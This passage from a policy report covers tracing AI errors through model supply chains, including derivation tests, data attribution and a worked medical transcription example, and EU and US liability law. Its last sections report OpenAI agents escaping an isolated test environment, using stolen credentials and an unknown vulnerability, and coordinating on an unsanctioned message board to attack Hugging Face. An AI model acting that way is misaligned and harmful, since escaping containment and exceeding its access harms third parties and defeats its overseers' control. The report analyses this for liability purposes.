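The same approach works for the transcription product. An investigator can run the recording that led to the error through both A's unmodified model and B's fine-tuned version. If A's model repeatedly gets the dose right and B's gets it wrong, B's fine-tuning contributed to the error. If both get it wrong, the weakness existed before B's fine-tuning, although B might have been able to catch it in testing. The investigator only needs to be able to run both versions, so A does not have to hand over its weights.

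With both sets of weights, an investigator can look inside. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, measure how much fine-tuning contributes to the processing of a single prompt. At each layer of the fine-tuned model, they calculate what the original layer would have produced from the same input and treat the difference as the contribution of fine-tuning. They add up each kind of contribution across the layers and calculate

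TuCo = F ÷ (P + F),

where F is the size of the total from fine-tuning and P the size of the total from the original model. If F is 1 and P is 3, TuCo is 0.25. This measures the size of an effect, not whether it was harmful. A tiny contribution may be enough to change one digit, so a low score would not clear B.

Another method estimates what would have happened without a whole stage of training. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, checked their estimates by retraining models without that stage. On photographs of faces, online comments and chest X-rays, the correlation between estimated and actual effects ranged from 0.55 to 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect match. The method needs a detailed record of the training run, and it is not yet known whether it can work on very large models. Its possible error also grows with the amount of training that follows a stage,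 so it should be more reliable for B's late fine-tuning than for A's early training.

B may not need an estimate, because repeating its own stage is cheap. At the H100 speed and price assumed earlier, fine-tuning A's model on a billion tokens of hospital records would take one chip about 208 hours and cost about $420. B could therefore repeat the fine-tuning without hospital D's records, several times to allow for chance, and see whether the error disappears. Repeating A's original training would take 10,000 times as much computation and cost about $4.2 million.

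### Does one model descend from the other?

These comparisons assume that B's model really does descend from A's. If B denies it, or never knew, a derivation test can help.

In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) present a test that requires only asking the suspect model questions, though the tester needs fuller access to the suspected parent. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, they select 40 that the parent reliably gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model rarely does. They then count how often the suspect gives the same wrong answers. Shared mistakes are better evidence than shared correct answers, as they are when a teacher suspects that one pupil has copied another.

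In trials on 770 pairs of models, Stemma identified 87.8% of related pairs when set to raise false alarms on 1% of unrelated ones. Four rival tests identified between 7% and 19%. Even a 1% false alarm rate matters if a regulator searches widely. If 20 out of 1,000 models descended from A's, the test would find about 18 of them and wrongly flag about 10 others. It is much more useful for checking one suspect when there is already other evidence, and its inventors warn against enforcing on its result alone. They also did not test it against a company that deliberately alters its model's answers to avoid detection.

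Error rates also depend heavily on how the methods are tested. One of the four rivals, Model Provenance Testing, identified only 19% of related pairs in the Stemma trials. But when *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng et al., 2026) tested it on another collection of models, it missed only 14 of 160 derived models and raised one false alarm in 2,400 comparisons. One likely reason for the difference is that many of the Stemma trials sent questions to the parent model as plain text but to the suspect model in a chat format. When both received plain text, the best rival's detection rate rose to 82%. A court should therefore ask for error rates measured under conditions like those of the case.

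Li and colleagues address the different question of which of two related models came first. Their method needs the weights of both models and of a third from the same family. If fine-tuning moves two models' weights equal distances from their parent's in unrelated directions, the two models lie at right angles as seen from the parent. Seen from either child, the parent and the sibling are only 45 degrees apart. The model with the wider angle is therefore probably the parent. The method was right for 95.3% of parent–child pairs, judged against the family links that developers had declared on Hugging Face.

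Another method, from *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), lists a model's likely relatives with a controlled error rate. In one experiment, two of the 50 candidates were true relatives, and the lists averaged 2.1 models and included the true relatives 96% of the time. *Independence Tests for Language Models* used model weights to trace each layer of two small Llama 3.2 models to particular layers of a larger Llama 3.1 model.

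A South Korean dispute shows the danger of relying on a crude measure of similarity between models. KoreaTechDesk reported that the head of Sionic AI suggested a model from Upstage might be a fine-tuned version of a Chinese one, because certain parameters in the two were 96.8% similar. A later analysis, *solar vs glm*, concluded that those parameters alone could not show whether this was true. A similarity score is weak evidence of shared origin without a measurement of how similar unrelated models are.

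Even a perfect derivation test would show only that B's model came from A's, which is one arrow on the map. It would not show that A's model caused the wrong dose.

### Which training examples were responsible?

Training-data attribution is the attempt to find the documents that led a model to give a particular answer. Most methods estimate how much the answer would have changed if a document had been left out of training. They need the model's weights and training data, which outsiders rarely have.

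*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several attribution methods on invented facts, so the researchers knew which documents had taught each one. When a single document taught each fact, the TRAK method ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. When 50 differently worded documents taught each fact, fewer than 10% of the right ones appeared among its top 50. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. TRAK failed almost completely when the researchers added irrelevant documents phrased like the test question.

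They found two correctable causes. First, the methods averaged their scores over a whole document, which could hide the few decisive words. Second, the methods used a signal proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct word. When p is 99%, the signal shrinks to a hundredth of its full size, even though this is when the model has learned the fact best. Removing that factor and counting only the highest-scoring words raised the success rate by 35 to 72 percentage points.

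This is a large improvement, but the tests used fairly small sets of invented facts. A model's habit of writing a common dose may come from thousands of ordinary notes, none of which made much difference alone. In that case, attribution could show at most that one hospital's records mattered as a group. Reuel and colleagues include tracing a model's behaviour to its data among the unsolved technical problems of AI governance.

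### Keeping the evidence

All these tests depend on records from the day of the error. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend logging which version of a system made each decision, its settings, the timing of vendors' updates and any manual changes. They warn that vendors may not keep old versions and employers may not record their settings. For the transcription product, the log should also include the system prompts from A and B, any documents the product retrieved, and the note before and after the doctor edited it.

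Investigators need to replay a recording many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. If an error occurs once in 200 attempts, 100 replays have only a 39% chance of reproducing it, while 600 have a 95% chance. Investigators therefore learn very little from a few replays that show no error.

Medical recordings are sensitive, which is a good reason not to send copies to every firm in the chain. The clinic could keep the recording while A and B keep only the version numbers, settings and a digital fingerprint of each file. This would let an investigator match the records later without creating several new collections of patient data.

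### A passage from a drug handbook

Copyright disputes raise the same problem, sometimes in an easier form. Suppose the publisher of a drug handbook finds that a note written by B's product contains a long passage from the book, almost word for word. A may have trained its model on the handbook. Staff at hospital C may have pasted the passage into patient records. The product may have looked it up while writing the note, or the doctor may have included it in a template.

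Investigators can check the last two possibilities quickly in the call log. If the passage was in the template or a retrieved document, the model may have copied it. If not, they can give A's unmodified model the opening words and see whether it continues with the handbook's text. If it does, the passage was very probably in A's training data. If only B's version reproduces it, the hospital records are the obvious place to look.

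A long, distinctive passage is easy to search for. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, a simple word-matching method did well throughout because the invented facts contained unusual names. But a popular passage may appear on hundreds of websites, so finding it in A's data would not show which copy the model learned from. Short instructions are even weaker evidence, because there are few ways to write "take one tablet twice a day".

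The training data are only part of the reason a model reproduces a text. A also affects this by choosing how often to repeat a document in training and whether to block long copied passages. The prompt matters too, because a user who types in the first half of a page is much more likely to get the second half than a doctor dictating a note. The publisher should test ordinary prompts as well as ones designed to extract the text. Whether A copied the handbook when it collected its data is a separate question. A's records could show this even if no output ever resembled the book.

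### A wrong dose

Now suppose a doctor says "fifteen milligrams", the product writes "fifty", and the patient takes too much. The clinic had turned on a setting that makes notes shorter. Investigators replay the recording 1,000 times under each of four conditions and count the wrong doses. The numbers are invented:

| Model | Standard notes | Short notes |
|---|---|---|
| A's unmodified model | 2 | 3 |
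| B's fine-tuned model | 4 | 60 |

B's fine-tuning alone adds two errors and the short-note setting alone adds one, but together they add 58, so 55 come from the combination. A formula could divide those 55 errors equally between the two, but the division would be a convention rather than a finding about the cause. The experiment still shows that A's model makes few such errors under either setting, and that B could have found the problem by testing its product with short notes.

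B could then retrain its model repeatedly, leaving out a different hospital's records each time. If the 60 errors fell to five without D's records, investigators would examine those records for mistakes. They might find none, because 50 milligrams could be the correct dose for most of D's patients. The fault would then lie in how B used accurate records.

| Party | Evidence it holds | What that evidence could establish |
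|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Recording, settings, and the note before and after editing | What the doctor said, and whether anyone corrected the note |
| B | Its model versions, prompts, fine-tuning data, call logs and test results | Whether the error began with fine-tuning, and whether B had tested for it |
| A | The original model, its version history, training data and known faults | Whether the weakness was already there, and whether A had warned B |
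| Hospitals C and D | Original patient records | Whether the data were wrong before B received them |
| Cloud company | Records of usage and outages | Whether a technical failure interrupted the service |
| Patient | Medical history and evidence of the injury | What harm followed, but almost nothing about its technical cause |

The patient most needs an explanation but has the least evidence, so some liability laws let a court presume causation when it is too difficult to prove. The firms have most of the evidence, but they also have a reason to examine only the parts that would clear them. An independent expert with temporary access to both models could run the four-way test without revealing either firm's secrets to the other.

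That expert can test only what still exists. If B retrains its model every six months and deletes the old version, the version that wrote the note may be gone before the patient finds a lawyer. Keeping it would cost little, since a model with 50 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 100 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop.

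## How does liability law divide a loss among the companies in the chain?

Even when the cause of the wrong dose is known, the patient and the firms still have to resolve who pays for it. The injured patient has to win compensation from at least one firm, which can then try to recover part of the money from the others. A patient can often succeed while knowing little about the supply chain, but the outcome of a dispute between the firms depends on what each contributed. European rules that apply from 9 December 2026 make the patient's claim much easier and leave disputes between firms mostly to national law.

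### What an injured person has to prove

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. To win a negligence claim against B, which sells the transcription product, a patient normally has to prove that B had a duty to take care, that it did less than a careful firm would have, that this failure caused the injury, and what the injury cost. Medical records and bills can show the cost. To prove carelessness, the patient needs inside information about the chain, such as whether A had warned B that A's language model confused similar numbers, and what B tested before it sold the product.

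Under strict product liability, a company that makes a defective product must pay for the harm the defect causes, even if the company was careful. The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is much harder when a language model occasionally transcribes a number incorrectly than when a kettle explodes.

A patient can bring both kinds of claim over the same injury. In the transcription example, the patient might sue A and B over a defective product. A claim against the clinic would be for negligence, because the clinic used the product but did not make it.

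### Dividing €900,000

Suppose the injury costs €900,000 and a court divides the fault among three firms. A is 50% at fault because it knew about the problem with numbers and told nobody. B is 30% at fault because it never tested doses, and the clinic is 20% at fault because its doctor signed the note without reading it. B is bankrupt and uninsured.

Under proportionate liability, each firm owes only its own share. The patient collects €450,000 from A and €180,000 from the clinic, but loses B's €270,000 because B is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the patient can claim the whole €900,000 from any one of them. If A pays it all, A has a right of contribution (called recourse in European law) to recover from the others what it paid beyond its own share. Legal systems differ on whether A must absorb B's share alone or can divide it with the clinic in proportion to their fault.

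| Who bears the loss | Proportionate liability | Joint and several, A absorbs B's share | Joint and several, A and the clinic divide B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €450,000 | €720,000 | €642,857 |
| B (bankrupt) | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Clinic | €180,000 | €180,000 | €257,143 |
| Patient | €270,000 | €0 | €0 |

The argument for joint liability is that A and the clinic should bear the risk of B's bankruptcy because they chose to do business with B and could have asked to see its insurance, while the patient did not choose B. The argument against it is that a firm with a small share of the fault may have to pay for everyone. If A were also bankrupt, or beyond the reach of the courts, the clinic would pay €900,000 even though it had only 20% of the fault. Large firms might respond by refusing to work with start-ups.

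Joint liability also reduces what the patient needs to know, because the patient has to find only one liable firm that can pay, and the firms can argue about percentages afterwards. Under proportionate liability, a patient who never learns that A exists loses A's €450,000 as well, and nobody can pay until the court has settled the percentages.

### The firm that can prevent the harm most cheaply

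Economists often judge liability rules by whether they put the cost of a harm on the party that can prevent it most cheaply, known as the least-cost avoider. Curl and Rozenshtein list this among seven factors that should shape AI rules.

Suppose the chance of a €900,000 injury is 2% a year, so the expected annual loss is €18,000. Any of the three firms could cut the chance to 0.5%, reducing the expected loss by €13,500. A could do it for €4,000 by training its model to mark unclear numbers, B for €10,000 with software that checks doses, and the clinic for €25,000 by having staff reread every note. A is therefore the least-cost avoider. The clinic's precaution would cost more than it saves even if nobody else acted.

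A's share of the loss affects whether it takes the precaution. If A expects to pay half of any loss, the precaution saves it €6,750 a year and costs €4,000, so A takes it. If A expects to pay only a fifth, the precaution saves it €2,700, so A doesn't take it, even though the group as a whole would gain. In this example, A needs to bear at least about 30% of the loss for the precaution to be worth taking.

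A supply chain map can list the firms that might have prevented a harm, but not what prevention would have cost each of them. Which firm could prevent an error at the lowest cost also depends on the type of error. Company A may be best placed to fix mixed-up numbers, but only the clinic can stop its staff from opening the wrong patient's file.

### Software as a product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a law from 1985. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small Austrian businesses, Januschewsky (2026) notes that people used to disagree about whether software was a product. Article 4 of the new directive settles the question by counting software as a product, whether customers install it or use it online. According to the preamble, providers of AI systems count as manufacturers, so B, which sells the transcription product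 under its own name, is a manufacturer.

A is very probably liable too. Under Article 8, the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. A component is any item, tangible or intangible, that a firm integrates into a product or connects to it. A's language model fits this definition, although the preamble mentions AI systems and not models. The patient records from hospitals C and D are less clearly components, because information, such as the contents of an e-book, is not a product under the directive. If a court treated the records as information, the patient could still claim from B, but B might have no product liability claim against the hospitals.

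The directive exempts free and open-source software that its makers develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If B builds on a volunteer's model, B, not the volunteer, is liable for that model's defects. Software that a company gives away for commercial reasons is not exempt. Januschewsky thinks that a free tool on a company's website would probably not qualify. According to the preamble, open-source licences let anyone run, change and redistribute the software freely. A downloadable model whose licence forbids certain uses, such as Google's Gemma, may therefore fall outside the exemption.

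Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they do not use for work. A job applicant challenging a discriminatory hiring tool, or a bank trying to recover bad loans, would have to rely on other laws.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so B would not escape liability just by printing "check all doses" on every note. Releasing a better version does not in itself prove that the old one was defective. Without that rule, B might hesitate to release an update for fear that it would look like an admission of a defect.

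The new rules cover products that firms place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, but a correction changed it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of the member states. A substantial modification creates a new product, even if it comes from an update or the AI system's own continuous learning. If B first sold its product in 2025 and it injures someone in 2027, the court may need version records showing what B changed in between to decide whether the old or the new law applies.

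### Firms that modify someone else's product

Article 8 treats a firm as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Product safety law decides which changes are substantial. Where that law sets no threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk.

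Hacker and Holweg argue that firms which substantially modify a general-purpose model become manufacturers under this rule. They are probably right, but B is a manufacturer anyway because it develops a product and puts its own name on it. This is true even if B's fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the original model's computation, the AI Act's threshold for becoming a new provider. The rule on modification matters more for a hospital group that buys B's finished product and retrains it to recommend treatments.

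The hospital group would have a defence if it could prove that the defect lay in a part of the product that its modification did not affect. A firm that had only redesigned the menus could use this defence easily, but an unaffected part of a model is hard to identify after fine-tuning. The group could replay the failing recording on B's original version and show that this version made the same mistake. This would be good evidence that the defect existed before the modification, but a court would still have to accept that the defect relates to an unaffected "part".

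Component makers have a different defence. A is not liable if it proves that the defect resulted from the design of B's product or from B's instructions. A could support this defence with a replay test like the invented one, in which most errors came from combining B's fine-tuning with short notes.

Manufacturers are also normally not liable if the defect probably arose after the sale. But this defence does not apply to defects in software, updates or substantial modifications within the manufacturer's control, or to a lack of updates needed for safety. A manufacturer keeps control while it can supply updates, or if it authorises someone else's changes. A company that sells fine-tuning as an online service might therefore remain responsible for some of what its customers do with that service.

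The remaining defence relevant to AI firms applies when nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so B could not escape liability by arguing that its own engineers had missed a published paper. Member states may keep stricter rules on this defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

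### Evidence and presumptions

Patients rarely have the evidence a technical case needs. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets by restricting who may read a document or attend a hearing. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. B might have to produce test results, call logs and any warnings it received from A, and compile them into new documents.

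This lets the patient trace the chain one company at a time. B's documents would normally show that A supplied the language model. But the order covers only what the defendant has, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so the patient may have to sue A as well to get A's records.

If disclosure is not enough, Article 10 lets the court presume some of what the patient would otherwise have to prove.

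| What the patient shows | What the court presumes | In the transcription example |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | B withholds its test results |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | B's product lacks logs that the law requires |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in normal use | A defect | The recording clearly says "fifteen" and the note says "fifty" |
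| The product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect | The causal link | The patient has the symptoms of an overdose |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the link or both | The patient would have to explain how the model works inside |

The last row matters most for AI. Machine learning is one of the preamble's examples of complex technology, and a claimant need not explain an AI system's specific characteristics to show that proof is too difficult. If the evidence makes a defect 60% likely, a court that normally requires a high degree of probability would reject the claim. Under Article 10, the court could instead presume the defect and leave B to rebut it.

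A wrong number in a note is less certain to count as an obvious malfunction. The preamble's example is an exploding glass bottle, and B would argue that every transcription product makes occasional mistakes. The patient could answer that the public expects more from medical software than from a subtitling tool.

Businesses worry that courts will apply the presumptions too readily. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the European Commission for guidance on them. The Forum has a point about consistency. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for "excessive difficulties", although the directive does not expressly allow countries to vary that threshold. The businesses' worry is a weaker argument against presumptions in general, because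 defendants can rebut all of them and usually hold the evidence to do so.

A gap in the rules favours firms that keep poor records. A defendant has to disclose only the evidence at its disposal, so B might avoid the presumption for withholding evidence if it had deleted the old version of its model before anyone complained. The presumption for missing logs applies only where a law requires logs, and the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027 at the earliest.

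### Where a map is still needed

The directive also makes it easier to find someone to sue. A patient can usually claim from the firm whose name is on the product. If A or B is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative in the EU can be liable. If the patient cannot identify a liable firm in the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or names its own supplier, within one month.

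Patients also have time to investigate, because the three-year limit on suing starts only when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the firm that is liable. Claims normally expire ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

Article 12 holds all firms liable under the directive jointly and severally, so the patient can claim the full loss from B once they have found it. B cannot reduce what it owes the patient by blaming a doctor who missed the error. B can then seek recourse from A, under conditions that Article 14 leaves to national law.

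B may get little help from the presumptions at this stage. The directive allows claims by anyone who takes over the injured person's rights, and some national laws transfer those rights to a firm that has paid, so B might try to use the presumptions against A. But a company that builds AI products will have trouble persuading a judge that AI is too complicated for it to investigate. B will probably need to prove which version of A's model it used, what A had told it and where the error began.

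A company with poor records can bear more than its fair share of a loss. Suppose B has paid the patient €900,000 and its fair share is 30%, or €270,000, so it should recover €630,000 from the others. If poor records leave B with only a 40% chance of winning that claim, it recovers €252,000 on average and bears €648,000, which is 2.4 times its fair share.

| Task | Knowledge of the chain required | What can replace missing knowledge |
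|---|---|---|
| Finding someone to sue | One liable firm | The name on the product; the distributor's duty to name a firm |
| Proving a defect and its effects | Often little | Disclosure and presumptions |
| Collecting the money | One liable firm that can pay | Joint and several liability |
| Rebutting a presumption | The defendant's own product, and often its suppliers' components | Nothing in the directive |
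| Recourse between firms | Component, version, cause and contract terms | National law, or an agreement made in advance |

The directive therefore moves much of the need for a map from patients to companies. This is sensible because companies can collect the information while building the product, and the risk of paying for a supplier's mistake gives them a reason to.

### Contracts that push the loss downstream

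A's standard terms might require B to indemnify A, which means covering A's losses, against any claim that arises from B's product. Article 15 prevents such a clause from reducing what A owes the patient, but A could pay the patient and then claim the money back from B.

In the €900,000 example, suppose B is still in business and has €400,000. Without an indemnity, B pays its share of €270,000, A pays €450,000 and the clinic pays €180,000. With the indemnity, B owes both its own share and A's, a total of €720,000. B goes bankrupt after paying its €400,000, and A pays the remaining €320,000, which is €130,000 less than it would have paid without the clause. Unless B has insurance that covers the indemnity, the clause cannot save A more than that, because A remains liable to the patient for whatever B cannot pay.

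An indemnity like this can also make the product less safe, and it does the most damage when the firm that accepts the risk cannot see it. If B covers all of A's losses, A gains nothing by spending €4,000 on a model that marks unclear numbers. If B knows about the weakness, it could solve this by offering A €6,000 to do the work, which is cheaper than spending €10,000 on its own dose checker. Otherwise, B won't make the offer and may not build the dose checker either. If neither firm acts, the expected loss stays €13,500 a year higher than it needs to be.

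There is a reasonable case for some indemnities. B knows that doctors will rely on its notes, while A may earn a fraction of a cent from each note and not know what its customers do with the text. If A had to bear every loss, it might raise its prices for everyone or refuse medical customers. B can also insure its own product more easily than A can insure thousands of products it doesn't know about. These arguments support making B responsible for how it uses the model, but they don't justify making B pay for a fault that A knew about and didn't disclose.

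The directive's one special rule for small software makers protects them mainly as suppliers. Under Article 12, a firm that builds a small company's software into its own product can waive by contract its right of recourse against that company. The supplier must have been a micro or small enterprise when it placed the component on the market, which generally means fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets, counting its partner and linked companies. The injured person can still sue the small supplier.

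The directive lets small suppliers obtain a waiver of recourse from their buyers, which would help a start-up that sells a medical vocabulary tool to a large software company. The permission does little for B, a small firm that buys from A, a large one. A may want B to waive its recourse or promise an indemnity, and the directive doesn't expressly forbid either. B could argue that because the directive specifically permits this waiver for small suppliers, large ones may not obtain it, but Article 14 leaves recourse to national law, so the argument might fail.

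It is hard to tell how often uninformed small firms end up with the loss, because supply contracts are usually confidential and courts have not yet decided cases under the new directive. Small firms are at risk because they often accept standard terms and know little about the models they buy. Reed Smith advises companies to review their indemnity and recourse clauses and to secure access to the information they would need to defend a claim. Companies with large legal departments are more likely to do this and to get the terms they want. But patients and their lawyers prefer defendants who can pay, so they will bring some claims directly against A. Some large developers, including Microsoft and Google, have promised to protect business customers against certain copyright claims, so competition can also lead developers to take on some of their customers' losses.

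A useful reform would make a large supplier's indemnity enforceable only for risks it had disclosed. A could still pass on the risk of confused numbers, but it would have to tell B first. B could then test for the problem, ask for a lower price or choose another model.

### How many countries have adopted the rules

EU governments had to turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many were late. At least five of the 27 had adopted the necessary laws by then: Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania and Slovakia. The most recent count of the whole EU, by Reed Smith in August, found that three countries had finished, twelve had draft laws, seven were at an early stage and five had no known progress. Germany and Slovakia have finished since. The total may be higher, because the Netherlands was on course to adopt its law in the autumn.

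In late November, Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), which covers central and south-eastern Europe, showed that Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania had not finished putting the directive into national law. Austria had published a draft only on 23 October and had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

The delay affects patients directly because a directive binds governments. Until their country adopts it, patients generally cannot rely on it against a private company and have to use the older national law. Some countries may close the gap retroactively. Bulgaria's draft law, for example, would cover products sold after 8 December. A firm that sells the same software across Europe gains little from the delay, because it already has to comply in Germany.

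### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a firm's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. It would have applied to any harm for which national law allowed compensation, and both companies and individuals could have used it. A rejected job applicant might have received some of the help in proving a claim that the product liability rules now give an injured patient.

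The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 22 October 2026, the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued in the European Parliament about bringing back AI liability rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI with a phone charger that explodes in someone's house and asked for a liability act that also covers AI testing and development.

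Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led the Parliament's work on the AI omnibus, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook and that parts of it are not yet in force. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has also repeatedly said the Act is enough to deal with autonomous AI agents. The disagreement does not follow party lines exactly. In the same interview, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, named Axel Voss, a German centre-right member, among those who see gaps in the law.

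Harms that the new product liability directive leaves out support van Sparrentak's case better than the charger example does, because the directive already covers AI software that burns down a house. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face could not claim under the directive because it is a company. Even an individual victim might fail, since a developer can defend itself by proving that it had neither placed the model on the market nor put it into service. Both may be true of a model that escapes during a test.

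Kokalari's side is right that lawmakers have little evidence yet about how the existing rules work. Courts may find that ordinary negligence law, together with the new directive, compensates most victims, and small firms would have to pay for legal advice on a second set of rules. But the AI Act is a weak reason to reject liability rules, because it relies on safety duties and fines, and a fine does not compensate the victim.

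A narrow law on harm during testing seems easier to justify than reviving the whole proposal. Stanciuc notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. A law limited to testing would also need very little mapping, because the developer usually runs the test itself and no modifier or deployer has joined the chain yet.

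## What have American courts and legislators done when several companies built the system?

The United States has no single law like the European directive. People injured by AI rely mostly on state law on negligence and defective products, which judges have developed case by case. Federal statutes cover particular wrongs, such as discrimination in hiring. Judges have ruled on few disputes over systems that several companies built, and usually only on whether a claim may go ahead. Members of Congress have proposed several ways to decide who pays, but none had become law by early December 2026.

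### Google as the maker of a component

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a federal case in Florida, she sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google. The founders had worked on language models at Google before starting the company. Google did not sell the app, but Garcia alleged that Google had contributed money, staff, intellectual property and AI technology to its development. Google replied that the two companies were separate and that it had not designed or managed the app.

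In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component part.

The component-parts doctrine limits when a supplier is liable for harm caused by someone else's finished product. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, a supplier can be liable if its component is defective and the defect causes the harm. It can also be liable if it takes a substantial part in integrating the component into the product and that integration makes the product defective. A company that makes sound screws, for example, doesn't have to study every machine that contains them.

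In the transcription example, A would be liable by the first route if its language model were defective because it confused "fifteen" with "fifty". Such a defect could be hard to prove in a general-purpose model. In the invented replay test, A's unmodified model made two errors in 1,000 attempts, which may be acceptable in a chatbot but not in a medical record. A would argue that its model was sound and that B chose the wrong use for it. If the errors came from combining B's fine-tuning with short notes, the patient would have to use the second route, and A would be liable only if it had helped B build the product.

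An organisational map could show that Google supplied or invested in Character Technologies, but not how much Google's engineers helped design the app. That evidence is in contracts, emails and support records, which a claimant can usually demand only after the claim survives a motion to dismiss. This made Conway's ruling valuable to Garcia, even though it did not decide whether the allegations were true.

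Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided the app maker's wrongdoing, based partly on the computing services Google supplied. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, so a cloud company that knows little about its customers' products faces little risk from one. Cloud companies would learn more under know-your-customer rules, but checking a customer's identity and owners would not reveal that its app was unsafe.

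In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. As a result, no jury decided whether Google had made a component, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Other judges may follow her ruling, but they don't have to.

### A software vendor as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's software to screen applicants, and that he was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. Mobley is Black and over 40, and he has anxiety and depression. He sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

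Federal discrimination laws cover employers and their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, ruled that Workday could be an agent if, as Mobley alleged, employers had delegated to it the job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. She dismissed his alternative theory, that Workday was an employment agency. Under her test, a company might be an agent if its software takes part in the hiring decision, but not merely because an employer sorts applicants with its spreadsheet.

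This theory lets an applicant sue one vendor instead of 100 employers, few of which could explain how the software works. But it probably covers only the vendor that the employers deal with directly. If Workday's product contained another developer's language model, the employers would have delegated nothing to that developer and might never have heard of it. The theory also doesn't settle which vendor must change its software if two programs discriminate only when used together.

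In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which applicants aged 40 or over could join if they had applied through Workday since September 2020. Workday told the court that its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications in that period. In July 2025 Lin ordered Workday to list the customers that had switched on certain features from HiredScore, a business it had bought. That list is in effect a one-step supply chain map, and no public map would have contained it. Neither ruling found that the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does.

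### A victim outside the supply chain

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were not working for a customer. Boone (2026) explains in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that they escaped a testing environment that was supposed to be isolated, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers. The evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

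On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that developing such models without the necessary safeguards is a public nuisance because it endangers the public. He also alleges that OpenAI's safety promises are deceptive. He wants the court to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he challenges. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

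OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. This is a weak defence against the claim that the attack was foreseeable, because a problem known to the whole industry is easier to foresee, though it may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue. The company also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. The case is at an early stage, and the allegations are untested.

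A list of OpenAI's customers would not have identified Hugging Face as a likely victim. An organisational map might well have shown a link between the two, since OpenAI has published models on Hugging Face's site, but that link had nothing to do with the break-in. The useful records were OpenAI's internal records of which agents were running, which outside systems they could reach and what they did. A nuisance claim suits this kind of harm because it doesn't depend on a sale or a contract. But Bonta's suit seeks to change OpenAI's conduct, which would not in itself compensate Hugging Face.

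### The case for relying on existing law

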